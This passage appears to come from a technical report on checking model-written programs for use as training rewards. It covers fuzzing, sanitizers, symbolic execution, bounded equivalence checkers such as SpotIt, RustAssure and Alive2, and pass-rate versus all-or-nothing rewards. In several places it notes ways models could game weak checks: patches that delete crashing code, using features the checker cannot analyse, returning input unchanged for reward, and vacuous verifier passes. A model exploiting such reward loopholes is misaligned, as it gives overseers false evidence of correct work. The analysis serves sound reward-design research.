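The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes at once, with `if data == b"FUZZ"`. The input `FUZA` then runs the same code as `AAAA`, so the fuzzer discards it. Checksums cause the same problem. Coverage also gives little guidance when a fault has no branch of its own. Candidate A, the version of `unique` that sorts, is a single line without branches, so the first input covers all of it.

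### What a fuzzer detects by itself

Without another oracle, a fuzzer detects only crashes and hangs. In C and C++, many serious errors cause neither. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), a benchmark for repairing faults found by fuzzers, gives the example of a function that copies text into an eight-byte buffer without checking the text's length. A very long text crashes the program. An eight-character text needs nine bytes because C adds a terminator, and the extra byte may overwrite other data without any visible effect.

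Compiler-added sanitizers make such errors visible. Each kind covers different errors, as the instructions for the language models in *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), a system that searches for security faults, set out:

| Sanitizer | Examples of errors it detects |
| --- | --- |
| AddressSanitizer | Writing past the end of a buffer, using memory after releasing it |
| MemorySanitizer | Reading memory that the program never set |
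| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Integer overflow, following a null pointer |

A sanitizer report is a strong oracle because it needs no expected output. If the input was valid, reading outside a buffer is wrong whatever the program was meant to do. But sanitizers can't detect an ordinary wrong answer.

Candidate B, which drops every 0, shows the difference between reaching a fault and detecting it. Python compiles the condition `if x and x not in out` into two separate jumps. A fuzzer that records jumps would therefore keep the first list containing a 0, because it takes a new path. It would still report nothing, because B never crashes. The harness has to turn the wrong answer into a failure:

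```python
def fuzz_one(data):
    xs = to_list(data)
    assert unique(list(xs)) == list(dict.fromkeys(xs))
```

The fuzzer treats a failed assertion like any other crash. The assertion can compare the output with a reference, as it does here, or check a property. The function `to_list` turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into a valid input, for instance by reading each byte as an integer from −128 to 127. For more complicated inputs, somebody has to write a more complicated converter.

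### DIFUZZI

A language model can write the converter. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) presents a tool that compares Python or Java programs with a reference. The tool needs the reference, the candidate program and at least one example input, and can also use a task description.

1. A language model writes a generator that turns the fuzzer's bytes into inputs for the reference. For binary search, the generator builds a sorted list of distinct integers. It then either picks the target from the list or generates one independently, so that the search sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.
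2. The tool checks that the generator compiles and has the required function, that it handles 100 random byte sequences without an error or timeout, and that the reference finishes normally on every resulting input.
3. If a check fails, the model receives the error messages and the failing examples and repairs the generator. After three unsuccessful attempts, the tool stops without giving a score.
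4. The tool puts the reference and the candidate into one fuzz target, which runs both on each input and compares their outputs. Coverage from both programs guides the search. The tool leaves the generator out of the instrumentation, so that the fuzzer doesn't waste effort exploring the generator's own branches.
5. Fuzzing ends after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. The score is the share of inputs on which both programs gave the same output or both failed.

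Unlike DiffCodeGen, which fuzzes a single program, this approach guides the search towards special cases that exist only in the candidate. The generator depends only on the reference, so the same generator can be used for every candidate for a task.

Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of programs from five benchmarks. Half of the candidates were reference solutions with one planted bug, and the others were separate solutions written by people or by the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. For comparison, three language models estimated the similarity of each pair without running the programs. The target for each method was the similarity measured by the benchmarks' own tests.

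| Method | Correlation with similarity on the benchmark tests | Differing pairs detected, separate solutions (%) | Reported counterexamples that were real, separate solutions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIFUZZI | 0.94 | 92 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.86 | 82 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 75 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.63 | 51 | 11 |

On the planted bugs, DIFUZZI detected every differing pair, as did Kimi and Gemini. On the separate solutions, which are closer to what a training run produces, DIFUZZI missed 8% of the differences that the benchmark tests had found. It covered an average of 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% in the Java ones, so high coverage of the reference did not guarantee detection.

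The 100% in the last column means that the tool ran both programs and confirmed that their outputs differed. Some of the inputs may still have been invalid, because the tool accepts any input on which the reference finishes normally, and a binary search, for example, finishes normally on an unsorted list. Only 8 of about 459,000 generated inputs made a reference fail, but that doesn't rule out invalid inputs of this kind. The evaluation also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which would be hard to measure against finite test suites because a program that passes the tests but fails under fuzzing may have a bug that the tests missed.

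### Fuzzing model-written code without a reference

*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) fuzzes model-written solutions to contest problems without comparing their outputs with a reference. A language model reads the task and the program, extracts the limits on the inputs and writes a harness that favours demanding inputs, such as those of the largest allowed size. The harness reports crashes, timeouts, different outputs for the same input, and signs of overflow, such as a negative result from adding large positive numbers.

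The system also tries to avoid wasting time on correct programs. A classifier estimates the probability that each program is faulty, using measures of the code's complexity and a language model's ratings of eight risks. The system skips programs that score below 0.3 and divides the available time among the rest in proportion to their scores. With 120 seconds for three programs scored 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, it would give them 80, 40 and 0 seconds. It stops fuzzing a program early if its coverage stops growing.

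The test set contained 336 faulty and 240 clean Java programs, according to the contest site's official tests.

| Method | Faulty programs detected | Time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written unit tests (ChatUniTest) | 163 (49%) | 69 |
| Equal fuzzing time for every program | 245 (73%) | 337 |
| SAFuzz | 226 (67%) | 141 |
| SAFuzz and ChatUniTest | 267 (79%) | 148 |

The 73% detection rate without a reference would probably be lower on ordinary code. Six of the twelve prompts behind these programs asked for a bug, and four of those six asked for integer overflow, slow algorithms, deep recursion or bad array indexes, the faults this harness detects best. The unit tests caught 41 faulty programs that SAFuzz alone had missed, presumably because they also check whether answers are right.

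Fuzzing also produced false alarms. The reported accuracy implies that fuzzing every program for an equal time flagged about 43 of the 240 clean ones, or 18%. SAFuzz flagged about 12, mostly because it never fuzzed 198 of the clean programs. It also skipped 33 faulty programs. In a training run, skipping a program would mean accepting it, so the classifier would give those 33 the full reward without testing them.

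### Properties as goals of the search

Signals other than coverage can also guide a search. If a property of a parser applies only to messages with the right prefix, length and checksum, random strings will almost never meet all three preconditions.

Mo, Ulfat and colleagues (2026), in *PROGRESS*, give partial credit for preconditions. Their system extends EvoSuite, a tool that evolves Java tests by altering and recombining sequences of method calls. This is a different technique from fuzzing bytes, but it uses a similar loop of altering tests and keeping the useful ones. If a property has $T$ preconditions and a test satisfies the first $p$ of them, the test's score is

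$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the test breaks the property} \\ T-p+1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and lower is better. A property that throws an unexpected error scores $T+2$. For the parser, an arbitrary string scores 4, a string with the right prefix 3, one that also has the right length 2, and a fully valid message 1. The search keeps the goal of covering new code, too.

Mo and colleagues tried this on 150 properties whose preconditions were hard to satisfy. With three minutes per property, PROGRESS satisfied all the preconditions of 70 properties, compared with 18 for jqwik, an ordinary property-based testing tool for Java. One property needed a data object with a field called "name". Jqwik's generator chose field names at random and failed all 1,000 times, while PROGRESS produced 5,100 suitable objects. A hand-written generator that always added the field would also have solved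 the problem.

The comparison somewhat favours PROGRESS, because Mo and colleagues kept only properties for which jqwik needed more than ten attempts to satisfy the first precondition. Even so, PROGRESS never reached the assertion for 80 of the 150 properties. One of those 80 required text in a strict table format, and small changes to the text brought the search no closer.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote properties for methods in 25 Java systems, and PROGRESS found 328 of 562 planted bugs (58%). It caught 71% of reversed conditions but only 20% of small changes to a boundary, such as `>` in place of `>=`. EvoSuite alone found none, because it had recorded the faulty program's behaviour as correct. The comparison shows that the properties helped, but not how much the guided search contributed, because Mo and colleagues didn't run the same properties without it.

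The 58% result also relied on giving the model the method's own code. With only the method's signature and documentation, the best configuration found 40%. A training task without a reference implementation is closer to the second case, because it has no trusted code from which to write properties.

### Patches that only stop the crash

AutoPatchBench is a security-repair benchmark of 136 faults in real C and C++ projects, each with a crashing input and a developer's fix. Meta tested a language model on 113 of the simpler faults, giving it the crash report and the relevant source code. The crash was the only oracle, so a patch passed if it compiled and the program no longer crashed on the original input. The model could retry up to ten times.

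The models produced such a patch for about 60% of the faults. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes. It also ran the patched program and the developer's version on the same inputs and compared arguments, return values and local variables around the change. Only 5–11% of the faults had a patch that passed everything. Security experts reviewed the patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived fuzzing:

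| Check | Patches remaining, out of 113 faults |
| --- | --- |
| Compiles and stops the original crash | 73 |
| Passes ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Passes the comparison with the developer's fix | 12 |
| Accepted by the experts | 5 |

Fuzzing for crashes let through 5 good patches and 39 wrong ones, some of which had just deleted the code that crashed. Comparison with the developer's fix filtered out 32 of the wrong patches and none of the good ones.

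Newer models still have this problem. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 faults. On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3% of the tasks passed all checks. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks and solved 59.2%. Shen and colleagues chose faults whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so the gap may be smaller for other faults.

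One example from an earlier benchmark involves mruby, a Ruby interpreter. Its compiler sometimes failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array, and mruby crashed later when another part tried to read the array. The developer fixed the compiler, but an agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped the reported crash, but similar commands still crashed mruby, and some ran with the wrong arguments without reporting an error.

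Shen and colleagues criticize AutoPatchBench's fuzzing for exploring the whole program instead of the fault in question. The directed fuzzer they used, which follows the path of the original crash and then departs from it, found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per fault, compared with 4 from ordinary fuzzing afterwards. They also compared only the program's final outputs, because two correct patches can differ internally. Removing this comparison would have raised the share of solved tasks by 8.1 percentage points. A manual review found that all 18 Codex patches that only this comparison rejected were wrong.

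### Fuzzing as a reward

Few published training runs seem to use fuzzing or sanitizer results as a reward, and most of those train models to write inputs, not programs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that learn to reproduce known security faults. An agent earns the reward if its input causes a sanitizer report with the same error type and crash location as the original. Both must match because large C projects can crash in dozens of unrelated ways. The developers rejected a language model as judge because it gave different verdicts on the same input.

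*Mastermind* (2026) trains a planning model with GRPO on the same kind of task and gives credit for intermediate milestones. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes CovRL-Fuzz, which rewards a model for JavaScript test programs that increase coverage. CovRL-Fuzz found 58 security bugs in interpreters.

Security rewards for models that write or repair programs often don't involve running the program on hostile inputs. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds the findings of Bandit, a tool that scans Python source code for risky patterns, to a reward for correctness. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) rewards patches for matching a known fix in meaning, without running them, and cites the lack of a reliable signal for this task.

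Meta suggests that the tooling around its patch generator could supply a reward. If that reward used only the generator's two checks, that a patch compiles and that it stops the original crash, most rewarded patches would be wrong. At least 39 of the 73 patches in the table above were wrong.

Running a fuzzer inside the reward also adds noise. The search is random, so two copies of the same wrong program in a group can get different rewards. Fixing the random seed doesn't fully solve this when each candidate's own coverage guides the search, because different candidates are then tested on different inputs.

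Limiting fuzzing by time gives slow programs an unfair advantage. In 60 seconds, a fuzzer can run a 1-millisecond program on 60,000 inputs but a 100-millisecond program on only 600. It may also test the same program on fewer inputs when the machine is busy. Fixing the number of inputs instead of the total time, with a separate time limit on each run, avoids both problems.

Fuzzing is also slow compared with running a short list of tests. One step of DeepSeek-R1's training had 512 answers. If every answer were a program fuzzed for DIFUZZI's full 60 seconds, fuzzing would take 8.5 hours of processor time per step, or 85 hours at Meta's ten minutes per program. In the instructions for *AutoPatch*, Meta recommends at least 80 processor cores and warns that one evaluation can take eight hours. Wienczkowski (2026), in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, notes that in ordinary software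 development, too, fuzzing rarely fits into the short automatic checks that follow each change.

### Fuzzing in advance and replaying the inputs

PatchBench avoids most of these problems by fuzzing before it sees any patch. The same method would work for a training task:

1. Before training, fuzz the reference together with some wrong programs, such as versions with planted bugs or failures from earlier training.
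2. Save the inputs that expose a difference or reach new code, and discard any that are invalid.
3. Run the reference several times on each remaining input, and discard those whose output varies. PatchBench uses three runs.
4. During training, run every candidate on the saved inputs and compare its outputs with the stored ones.

Every program in a group then runs on the same inputs, and computing the reward requires no search. *CWE-bench* (2026) defines a similarly repeatable reward for security repair, which is 1 only if the patch blocks a set of known exploits and the existing tests still pass. The harness should save the finished inputs rather than the fuzzer's raw bytes, because those bytes would produce different inputs if the generator later changed. It should also return no verdict if the saved inputs are missing, as they were for most of VERT's benchmarks.

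The saved inputs are a fixed list, so they can't cover every special case in a new candidate. Shen and colleagues manually reviewed Codex patches that had passed PatchBench's checks and found that 7.1% still left part of the fault in place.

A sensible compromise is to fuzz a sample of recently accepted programs between training steps and add any valid counterexample to the saved inputs. The slow search then runs outside the reward computation, and the saved inputs are updated to reflect the model's current mistakes.

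## Symbolic execution and bounded equivalence checking

A fuzzer finds a fault by trying inputs, whereas symbolic execution works out from the code which inputs would trigger it. It runs the program on unknowns instead of specific values and uses a solver to find an input for each path through the program. A solver is a tool that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and it can sometimes also prove that two programs give the same output for every input up to a given size.

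### Running candidate B on an unknown

Suppose candidate B, the version of `unique` that drops every 0, receives a list with one unknown integer, `[x]`. At `if x`, execution splits into two paths, because `x` could be 0 or any other number. Each path has a path condition, the constraint the input must satisfy for the program to take that path.

| Path condition | Candidate B's output | Right output |
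| --- | --- | --- |
| `x` is not 0 | `[x]` | `[x]` |
| `x` is 0 | `[]` | `[x]` |

The outputs differ on the second path, and the solver immediately returns `x = 0`. Random sampling from a wide range needs more than a thousand lists to find this fault reliably. The comparison `if data == b"FUZZ"` gives a coverage-guided fuzzer no feedback on partial matches, but a solver can satisfy it just as easily because the path condition contains the required value.

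Loops make the number of paths grow quickly. Candidate B's loop runs once per list element, and each element can be 0, equal to a value already kept, or new. That gives 2 paths for a list of one element, 5 for two, 203 for five and 678,570 for ten. Engineers call this growth path explosion, and they control it by limiting the size of the input, the number of loop iterations or the running time. A low limit would be enough to catch four of the five wrong versions of `unique`, which fail on `[2,1]`, `[0]`, `[]` and `[1,1]`.

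Some kinds of code are hard for solvers even on a single path:

- Multiplying or dividing two unknowns can produce conditions that take hours to solve.
- Floating-point numbers break ordinary algebra, because rounding can make `(a + b) - b` differ from `a`.
- Strings have unknown lengths, and programs convert them to numbers and dates in complicated ways.
- Calls to outside code need a symbolic run of that code or a simplified model of it. Candidate A consists almost entirely of two such calls, `set` and `sorted`.

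A simplified model of Python can also hide a fault. Candidate E, which compares numbers with `is`, fails only because of how Python stores large integers. A tool that treats integers as mathematical numbers would miss the fault.

### What a bounded proof establishes

Bounded equivalence checking gives the solver a single question about a candidate program $P$ and a reference $R$:

$$\text{Is there an input } x \text{ with } |x| \leq k \text{ and } P(x) \neq R(x)?$$

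If the solver finds such an input, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the programs agree on every input up to size $k$. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

A proof for lists of up to two 32-bit integers covers more than $10^{19}$ inputs, including all the rare ones, but no lists of three or more. A version of `unique` that stops after keeping 100 values would pass for every length bound $k$ up to 100 and still be wrong. Random testing can draw inputs of any size, but it only gives an upper bound on how often the program fails on them.

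The proof also depends on the solver's model of both programs, and it does not establish whether the reference is correct. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) warns against claiming an unbounded guarantee from a finite search just because the search used a solver.

### SpotIt and database queries

Database queries suit bounded checking because a very small database is often enough to tell two queries apart. In text-to-SQL tasks, a model translates a question into SQL, the standard database query language. The BIRD benchmark grades the model's query by running it and a human-written reference query on one stored database and comparing the sets of rows they return. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for a database on which the two queries return different results.

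In their simplest example, one query selects every `id` greater than 1 and the other every `id` greater than 2. For a table with a single row, the solver treats that row's `id` as an unknown $x$. The results differ only if exactly one query returns the row, so $x$ must be greater than 1 but not greater than 2. The solver finds $x = 2$, and a table containing only that row is the counterexample.

For real queries, SpotIt works in four steps:

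1. It translates both queries into logical conditions for tables of at most one row.
2. If the solver proves that the queries agree, SpotIt raises the limit by one row and tries again, up to five rows per table. Each call has a limit of 600 seconds.
3. If the solver finds a difference, SpotIt builds the database and runs both queries on it with ordinary database software. It reports the difference only if the results really differ.
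4. If the solver runs out of time or the queries use an unsupported feature, SpotIt reports no difference.

Step 3 matters because the solver's model is imperfect. For example, a query may sort posts by view count and take the first. If all the counts are missing, real database software may pick a different post from the one the model predicts. Step 3 confirmed between 93% and 96% of the solver's counterexamples.

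Klopfenstein and colleagues tested ten text-to-SQL methods on 1,533 BIRD questions. They had to extend an existing checker to handle strings and dates, which raised the share of query pairs it could process from about 85% to about 95%. When SpotIt found a counterexample, it took less than four seconds on average. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the methods' ranking changed. The table shows the four methods that led on the stored database. The last column shows the results of reusing every counterexample database to test all ten methods' queries.

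| Method | Stored database (%) | SpotIt (%) | SpotIt with shared counterexamples (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSC-32B | 71.3 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| GENA-2 | 70.5 | 59.8 | 59.1 |
| ALPHA | 69.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| GENA-1 | 69.2 | 59.5 | 59.0 |

Tiny databases exposed most of the differences. Raising the limit from one row to two found many more, but going beyond three added little.

The researchers examined 50 of CSC-32B's counterexamples by hand and found that the reference query was wrong in most of them. The generated query was at fault in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. If the sample is representative, errors in the generated queries account for only about 3 of the 12.5 points that CSC-32B lost.

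One BIRD question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of an antibody. The reference query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, whose author meant to exclude both `-` and `+-`. SQL treats `'+-'` as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only `-`. On BIRD's stored database, the reference query and the generated query return the same date of birth. SpotIt found a database with one patient where the results differ. The patient's value is `+-`, so the reference query returns that patient, while the generated query returns nobody.

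All ten methods disagreed with the reference on that question and 35 others. The reference was faulty in 31 of these 36 cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the methods were wrong in only 2. A reward based directly on SpotIt's verdicts would therefore have penalized many correct queries. But the same search is a good way to find faulty references before training, especially where several models disagree with the reference.

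SpotIt also can't analyse some features. On the harder benchmark Spider 2.0, it could process only 61% of the pairs from one model and 51% of those from GPT-5. It reports no difference for the rest, so a model trained on its verdicts could earn rewards by using unsupported features.

### RustAssure and C-to-Rust translation

Bai and Palit (2025), in *RustAssure*, apply symbolic execution to Rust functions that a language model translated from C:

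1. The system compiles both versions to LLVM IR, an intermediate code that C and Rust compilers share.
2. It replaces the arguments with unknowns and runs each version under KLEE, a symbolic execution engine, for up to 180 minutes.
3. It records every return value and changed argument as a formula over the unknowns.
4. It converts the formulas to graphs, removes harmless differences between the languages, and counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other. A count of 0 means that the formulas match.

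One of the bugs it found resembles candidate B. A function in a C library for reading CSV files stores a new block size, but the Rust version stores it only if the old size was not 0. KLEE's path condition for the Rust version contains this extra requirement, which also shows the programmer where the mistake is.

Bai and Palit compare graphs instead of using a solver because that was simpler to build. This can cause false alarms, since `x + x` and `2 * x` are equal but have different graphs. In two libraries they checked by hand, 51 of the 59 flagged functions were wrong. The false alarm rate may be higher elsewhere. In GPT-4o's translation of the image tool OptiPNG, 54 of 162 output values didn't match, yet the study lists no semantic bugs there.

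GPT-4o produced Rust that compiled for 158 of 176 functions from five code collections, and 72% of the output values matched. Across all four models tested, the system found 20 functions with subtle bugs. The fuzzer from FLOURINE, one of the systems in Hassnain's re-test, detected only 1 of the 20, but it didn't support the argument types of 14 of them, so the comparison is weak evidence about fuzzing in general.

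The system also replaces calls to other functions with stubs that return unknown values. This lets it check a function even if the rest of the translation doesn't compile, but it may miss faults in how functions work together. Hassnain later found such a fault in GPT-4o's translation of the CSV library. With a certain setting, the C code reports the empty field in `a,,b` as missing and the one in `a,"",b` as empty text, while the Rust code reports both the same way. The library passes each field to a function the caller supplies, and RustAssure's stubs hide such calls. RustAssure recorded no verdict on that translation.

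The check is also not exhaustive. The symbolic runs covered 72% to 96% of the Rust instructions, depending on the library and model. The five GPT-4o translations took about 43 hours on eight processor cores, or roughly two core-hours per function, which is far too slow to repeat for every program in a training run.

### Alive2, Trivet and the limits of solvers

Alive2 checks compiler optimizations in LLVM IR for refinement instead of strict equivalence. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) defines refinement as requiring the new code to give the same result on every input for which the old code is defined, and to add no undefined behaviour. An optimization therefore can't be wrongly rejected for behaving differently on inputs for which the old code is undefined.

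Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, describe three limits of Alive2:

- The solver can run out of time on wide integers, long pieces of code and complex formulas.
- Each proof covers one integer width, so a proof for 32 bits says nothing about 64.
- Alive2 copies out a loop a fixed number of times and leaves later iterations unchecked.

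They tested it on 30 valid rewrites without loops, half of them chosen to be hard for solvers. Alive2 proved 20 and hadn't finished the other 10 after two hours. For one of the 10, it had to prove that, for unsigned 32-bit integers, dividing $x$ by $y$ and multiplying the rounded-down result by $y$ never gives more than $x$. This is easy to see from how division works, but the solver reduces the arithmetic to a huge circuit of individual bits, which hides the reason.

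Finding errors was much easier. Alive2 refuted 29 of 30 invalid rewrites, typically in about a tenth of a second. A solver with a short time limit is therefore more useful for rejecting wrong programs than for certifying correct ones.

Liao and colleagues' own system, Trivet, first uses ordinary code to split the problem into cases and settle the routine ones. A language model then completes the proof in Lean, a proof language whose small core program checks every step. In a second branch, the model proposes a counterexample, which Lean also checks. Trivet settled 147 of 148 rewrites, including 60 without loops that covered every permitted integer width at once.

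Trivet can also prove some facts about loops that Alive2 can only check for a limited number of iterations. For example, one rewrite replaces a loop that divides by repeated subtraction with a single division. The loop may run billions of times, so unrolling the first few iterations proves very little. Trivet proves that if the partial result is correct before an iteration, it is still correct afterward, which covers any number of iterations.

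Trivet handles only integers and one simple form of loop, and it doesn't support memory operations. Its proofs for rewrites without loops averaged 11 minutes, so it is too slow for routine rewards, but it could check occasional hard cases outside the training loop.

### VERT's checks that compared nothing

VERT, one of the C-to-Rust systems in Hassnain's re-test, reported passes from the bounded model checker Kani. The harness was supposed to run the Rust translation and a trusted copy of the C function on the same unknown input, then assert that the results were equal. But it ran the translation on the fixed value 12, then chose an unknown input of 0 or 1 for the C copy. Hassnain found that none of the 90 recorded passes had reached the assertion, and classed 81 as vacuous.

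The checker reported success because the assertion never ran, probably because of a limit on loop iterations. If Kani stops following a run before the Rust loop has finished at 12, it checks nothing after the loop. If the assertion had run, it would have compared the Rust result for 12 with the C result for 0 or 1, and most correct translations would have failed.

The harness needed a higher bound as well as the same input on both sides. One defective translation computes $n^2$ where the C function computes $n(2n-1)$. Both return 0 for 0 and 1 for 1, so the translation would still pass a valid proof over those two inputs. At $n = 2$, the translation returns 4 and the C function returns 6.

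Hassnain found 48 defective translations in VERT. All of them had passed VERT's fuzzer, which usually had no saved inputs to replay, and 21 had also passed Kani. In those 21 cases, neither check had compared the programs on an input that exposed the defect, so the two passes were not the independent confirmation they appeared to be.

A checker should therefore have to reject a program known to be wrong before anyone trusts its passes. For a training task, the test has three parts:

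1. Replace the comparison with one that always fails. If the checker still reports success, it never reaches the comparison.
2. Plant a bug in the reference and check the result. The checker must return an input on which the two programs really differ when run, since a compiler error or a timeout would also count as a rejection.
3. Check a correct program written differently from the reference. The checker must accept it, or at least report that it can't decide.

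Whoever builds the reward should repeat this test for every task, because each task has its own inputs and loop limits. The planted bug should also be hard to reach, because a bug that changes the result for every input would show that the comparison works, but not that the bound is high enough.

### An equivalence checker as the reward

Equivalence checkers rarely seem to serve as training rewards. The clearest example is LLM-VeriOpt, which Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, built to train a model with 3 billion parameters to optimize LLVM IR. The model receives unoptimized code and writes a faster version, and Alive2's verdict enters the GRPO reward:

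$$r = t\,\bigl(1 + a(1+m)\bigr) + b.$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the answer has the right format, $a$ is 1 if Alive2 proves the new code correct, and $m$ is 1 if the code is identical to the output of `instcombine`, LLVM's hand-written optimizer for this kind of change. Each is 0 otherwise. $b$ measures the code's textual similarity to that output, from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong format | $b$ |
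| Right format, not proved correct | $1+b$ |
| Proved correct, different from `instcombine` | $2+b$ |
| Proved correct and identical to `instcombine` | 4 |

Similarity alone can't outweigh a proof. An unproved answer with a similarity of 0.95 gets a reward of 1.95, while a proved one with a similarity of 0.3 gets 2.3. The similarity term gives the model something to learn from when every answer in a group fails the check, which happens often early in training. Fang and colleagues report that training often collapsed for this reason when they applied GRPO directly to the small model.

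They therefore added several stages. An initial run collected the model's mistakes and Alive2's error messages. Supervised training then taught the model to recognize and correct such mistakes. After that, a second run rewarded correctness and a final one rewarded speed. The share of answers with new, provably correct code rose from under 20% to 90%. The model's code ran 2.3 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for `instcombine`. It beat `instcombine` in 20% of cases.

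These results show that a solver's verdict can work inside a training loop, at least for short pieces of code. They don't show how much the verdict contributed, because they compare the model before and after the whole procedure, which also included training on `instcombine`'s outputs. The reward also gives no credit for correct code that Alive2 can't prove correct. This is reasonable for an optimizer, which can always fall back on the original code, but for general programming it would discourage correct solutions that are hard to verify.

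A model that returns its input unchanged also gets a reward of at least 2, because that output is provably correct. The bonus for matching `instcombine` and the later reward for speed are meant to discourage this.

Other systems use tests for the reward or keep the checker out of training. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for writing code that passes test cases and runs fast. The model's code passed 96% of the tests, but it could still be wrong on other inputs. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) runs Alive2 only at inference, and the model tries again if the check fails.

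Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied proof-based training, in which a verifier checks programs against a formal specification. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, they found that partial credit for the conditions proved worked better than a pass-or-fail reward.

### Random inputs first, then the solver

Random inputs and solvers complement each other. Random inputs quickly reject programs with common faults, while a solver finds rare values that sampling misses. *VeriPIE* (2026), a text-to-SQL system, uses this order to select a query. It first checks that each query runs and returns the right kind of columns, then groups the survivors by their results, and also applies bounded checking with an extended version of SpotIt. A training harness could proceed as follows:

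1. Run every candidate on the boundary values, the random inputs and all counterexamples saved from earlier programs.
2. Give each survivor to the solver, starting with the smallest inputs and raising the bound until a fixed limit.
3. If the solver finds a difference, check that the input is valid and run both programs on it. Reject the candidate only if the outputs really differ, and save the input.
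4. If the solver proves agreement up to the bound, add a few larger inputs to look for faults that depend on size.
5. If the solver can't decide, go back to testing, with more random inputs or inputs saved from a fuzzer.

Reusing saved counterexamples takes little compute, as SpotIt's shared databases show. The solver can also be used before training starts, to check each bug planted in the reference. It can find an input that exposes the bug or prove that the change makes no difference up to the bound. A planted bug that the tests miss is then stronger evidence of a gap in the tests, because it is less likely to be a harmless change.

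How the reward treats undecided programs affects what the model learns. Rejecting them all would penalize correct programs with difficult arithmetic, and accepting them all would reward code that is hard to analyse. Testing them instead reduces both problems. Recording how often the solver fails to decide is still useful, because a rising share during training may mean the model is learning to write programs that the solver can't check.

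## Turning test outcomes into a training reward

Whichever oracle a harness uses, it ends up with a list of outcomes for each candidate program, one per input, and training needs a single number. Suppose the harness runs program $C$ on $n$ inputs, and let $s_k(C)$ be 1 if the oracle accepts the output on input $k$ and 0 otherwise. A crash or a timeout counts as 0. The two basic rewards are

$$R_{\text{all}}(C) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} s_k(C) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{share}}(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k(C).$$

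The first is the all-or-nothing reward, and the second is the share of inputs passed, or pass rate.

GRPO standardizes these rewards within each group. If the reward is all or nothing and a share $p$ of the group passes, each passing program gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failing one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

Suppose a group of eight programs for `unique` contains two correct ones, one copy of candidate B (which drops every 0) and five that always crash. The fixed tests accept B, so three programs pass and get +1.29 each, while the other five get −0.77. If the harness adds a generated list that contains a 0, B fails. The correct programs then get +1.73, and B gets −0.58 like the others. Training now pushes the model away from B instead of towards it, and the push towards the correct programs is a third stronger.

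### What the share of inputs measures

The table compares the two rewards for lists of five integers from −1000 to 1000. The last two columns are averages over many draws, because an all-or-nothing reward depends on whether the draw includes a failing input.

| Version of `unique` | Share passed | All of 100 passed | All of 1,000 passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (drops 0) | 0.9975 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
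| D (returns the input) | 0.995 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| A (sorts) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Candidate D ignores the task and still scores 0.995, while candidate A, which only gets the order wrong, scores 0.01. The share of tests passed depends on how often the generator draws an input that exposes the fault, which has little to do with how close the program is to correct.

In the group of eight, B's score of 0.9975 would give it an advantage of +1.29, the same to two decimal places as that of the correct programs, even though B failed on some of the harness's inputs. Running more inputs doesn't help, because B's average score stays the same, whereas its average all-or-nothing reward would fall towards 0.

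Researchers use the pass rate anyway because it gives the model something to learn from on hard tasks, where an all-or-nothing reward is often 0 for every sample in the group.

### Partial credit in practice

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether this helps. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 programming problems, generating 16 programs per problem at each step, and changed only the reward. They repeated one comparison with RLOO, which compares each reward with the mean of the others in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives average results on 403 held-out problems.

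| Model and method | One program correct (%), all or nothing | One program correct (%), pass rate | At least one of 16 correct (%), all or nothing | At least one of 16 correct (%), pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
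| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With the first model, the pass-rate reward led early in GRPO training, but the lead disappeared. By the end, the two versions of that model had different results on only 97 of the 3,521 training problems. Over 16 attempts, the pass-rate reward was slightly worse in all four comparisons.

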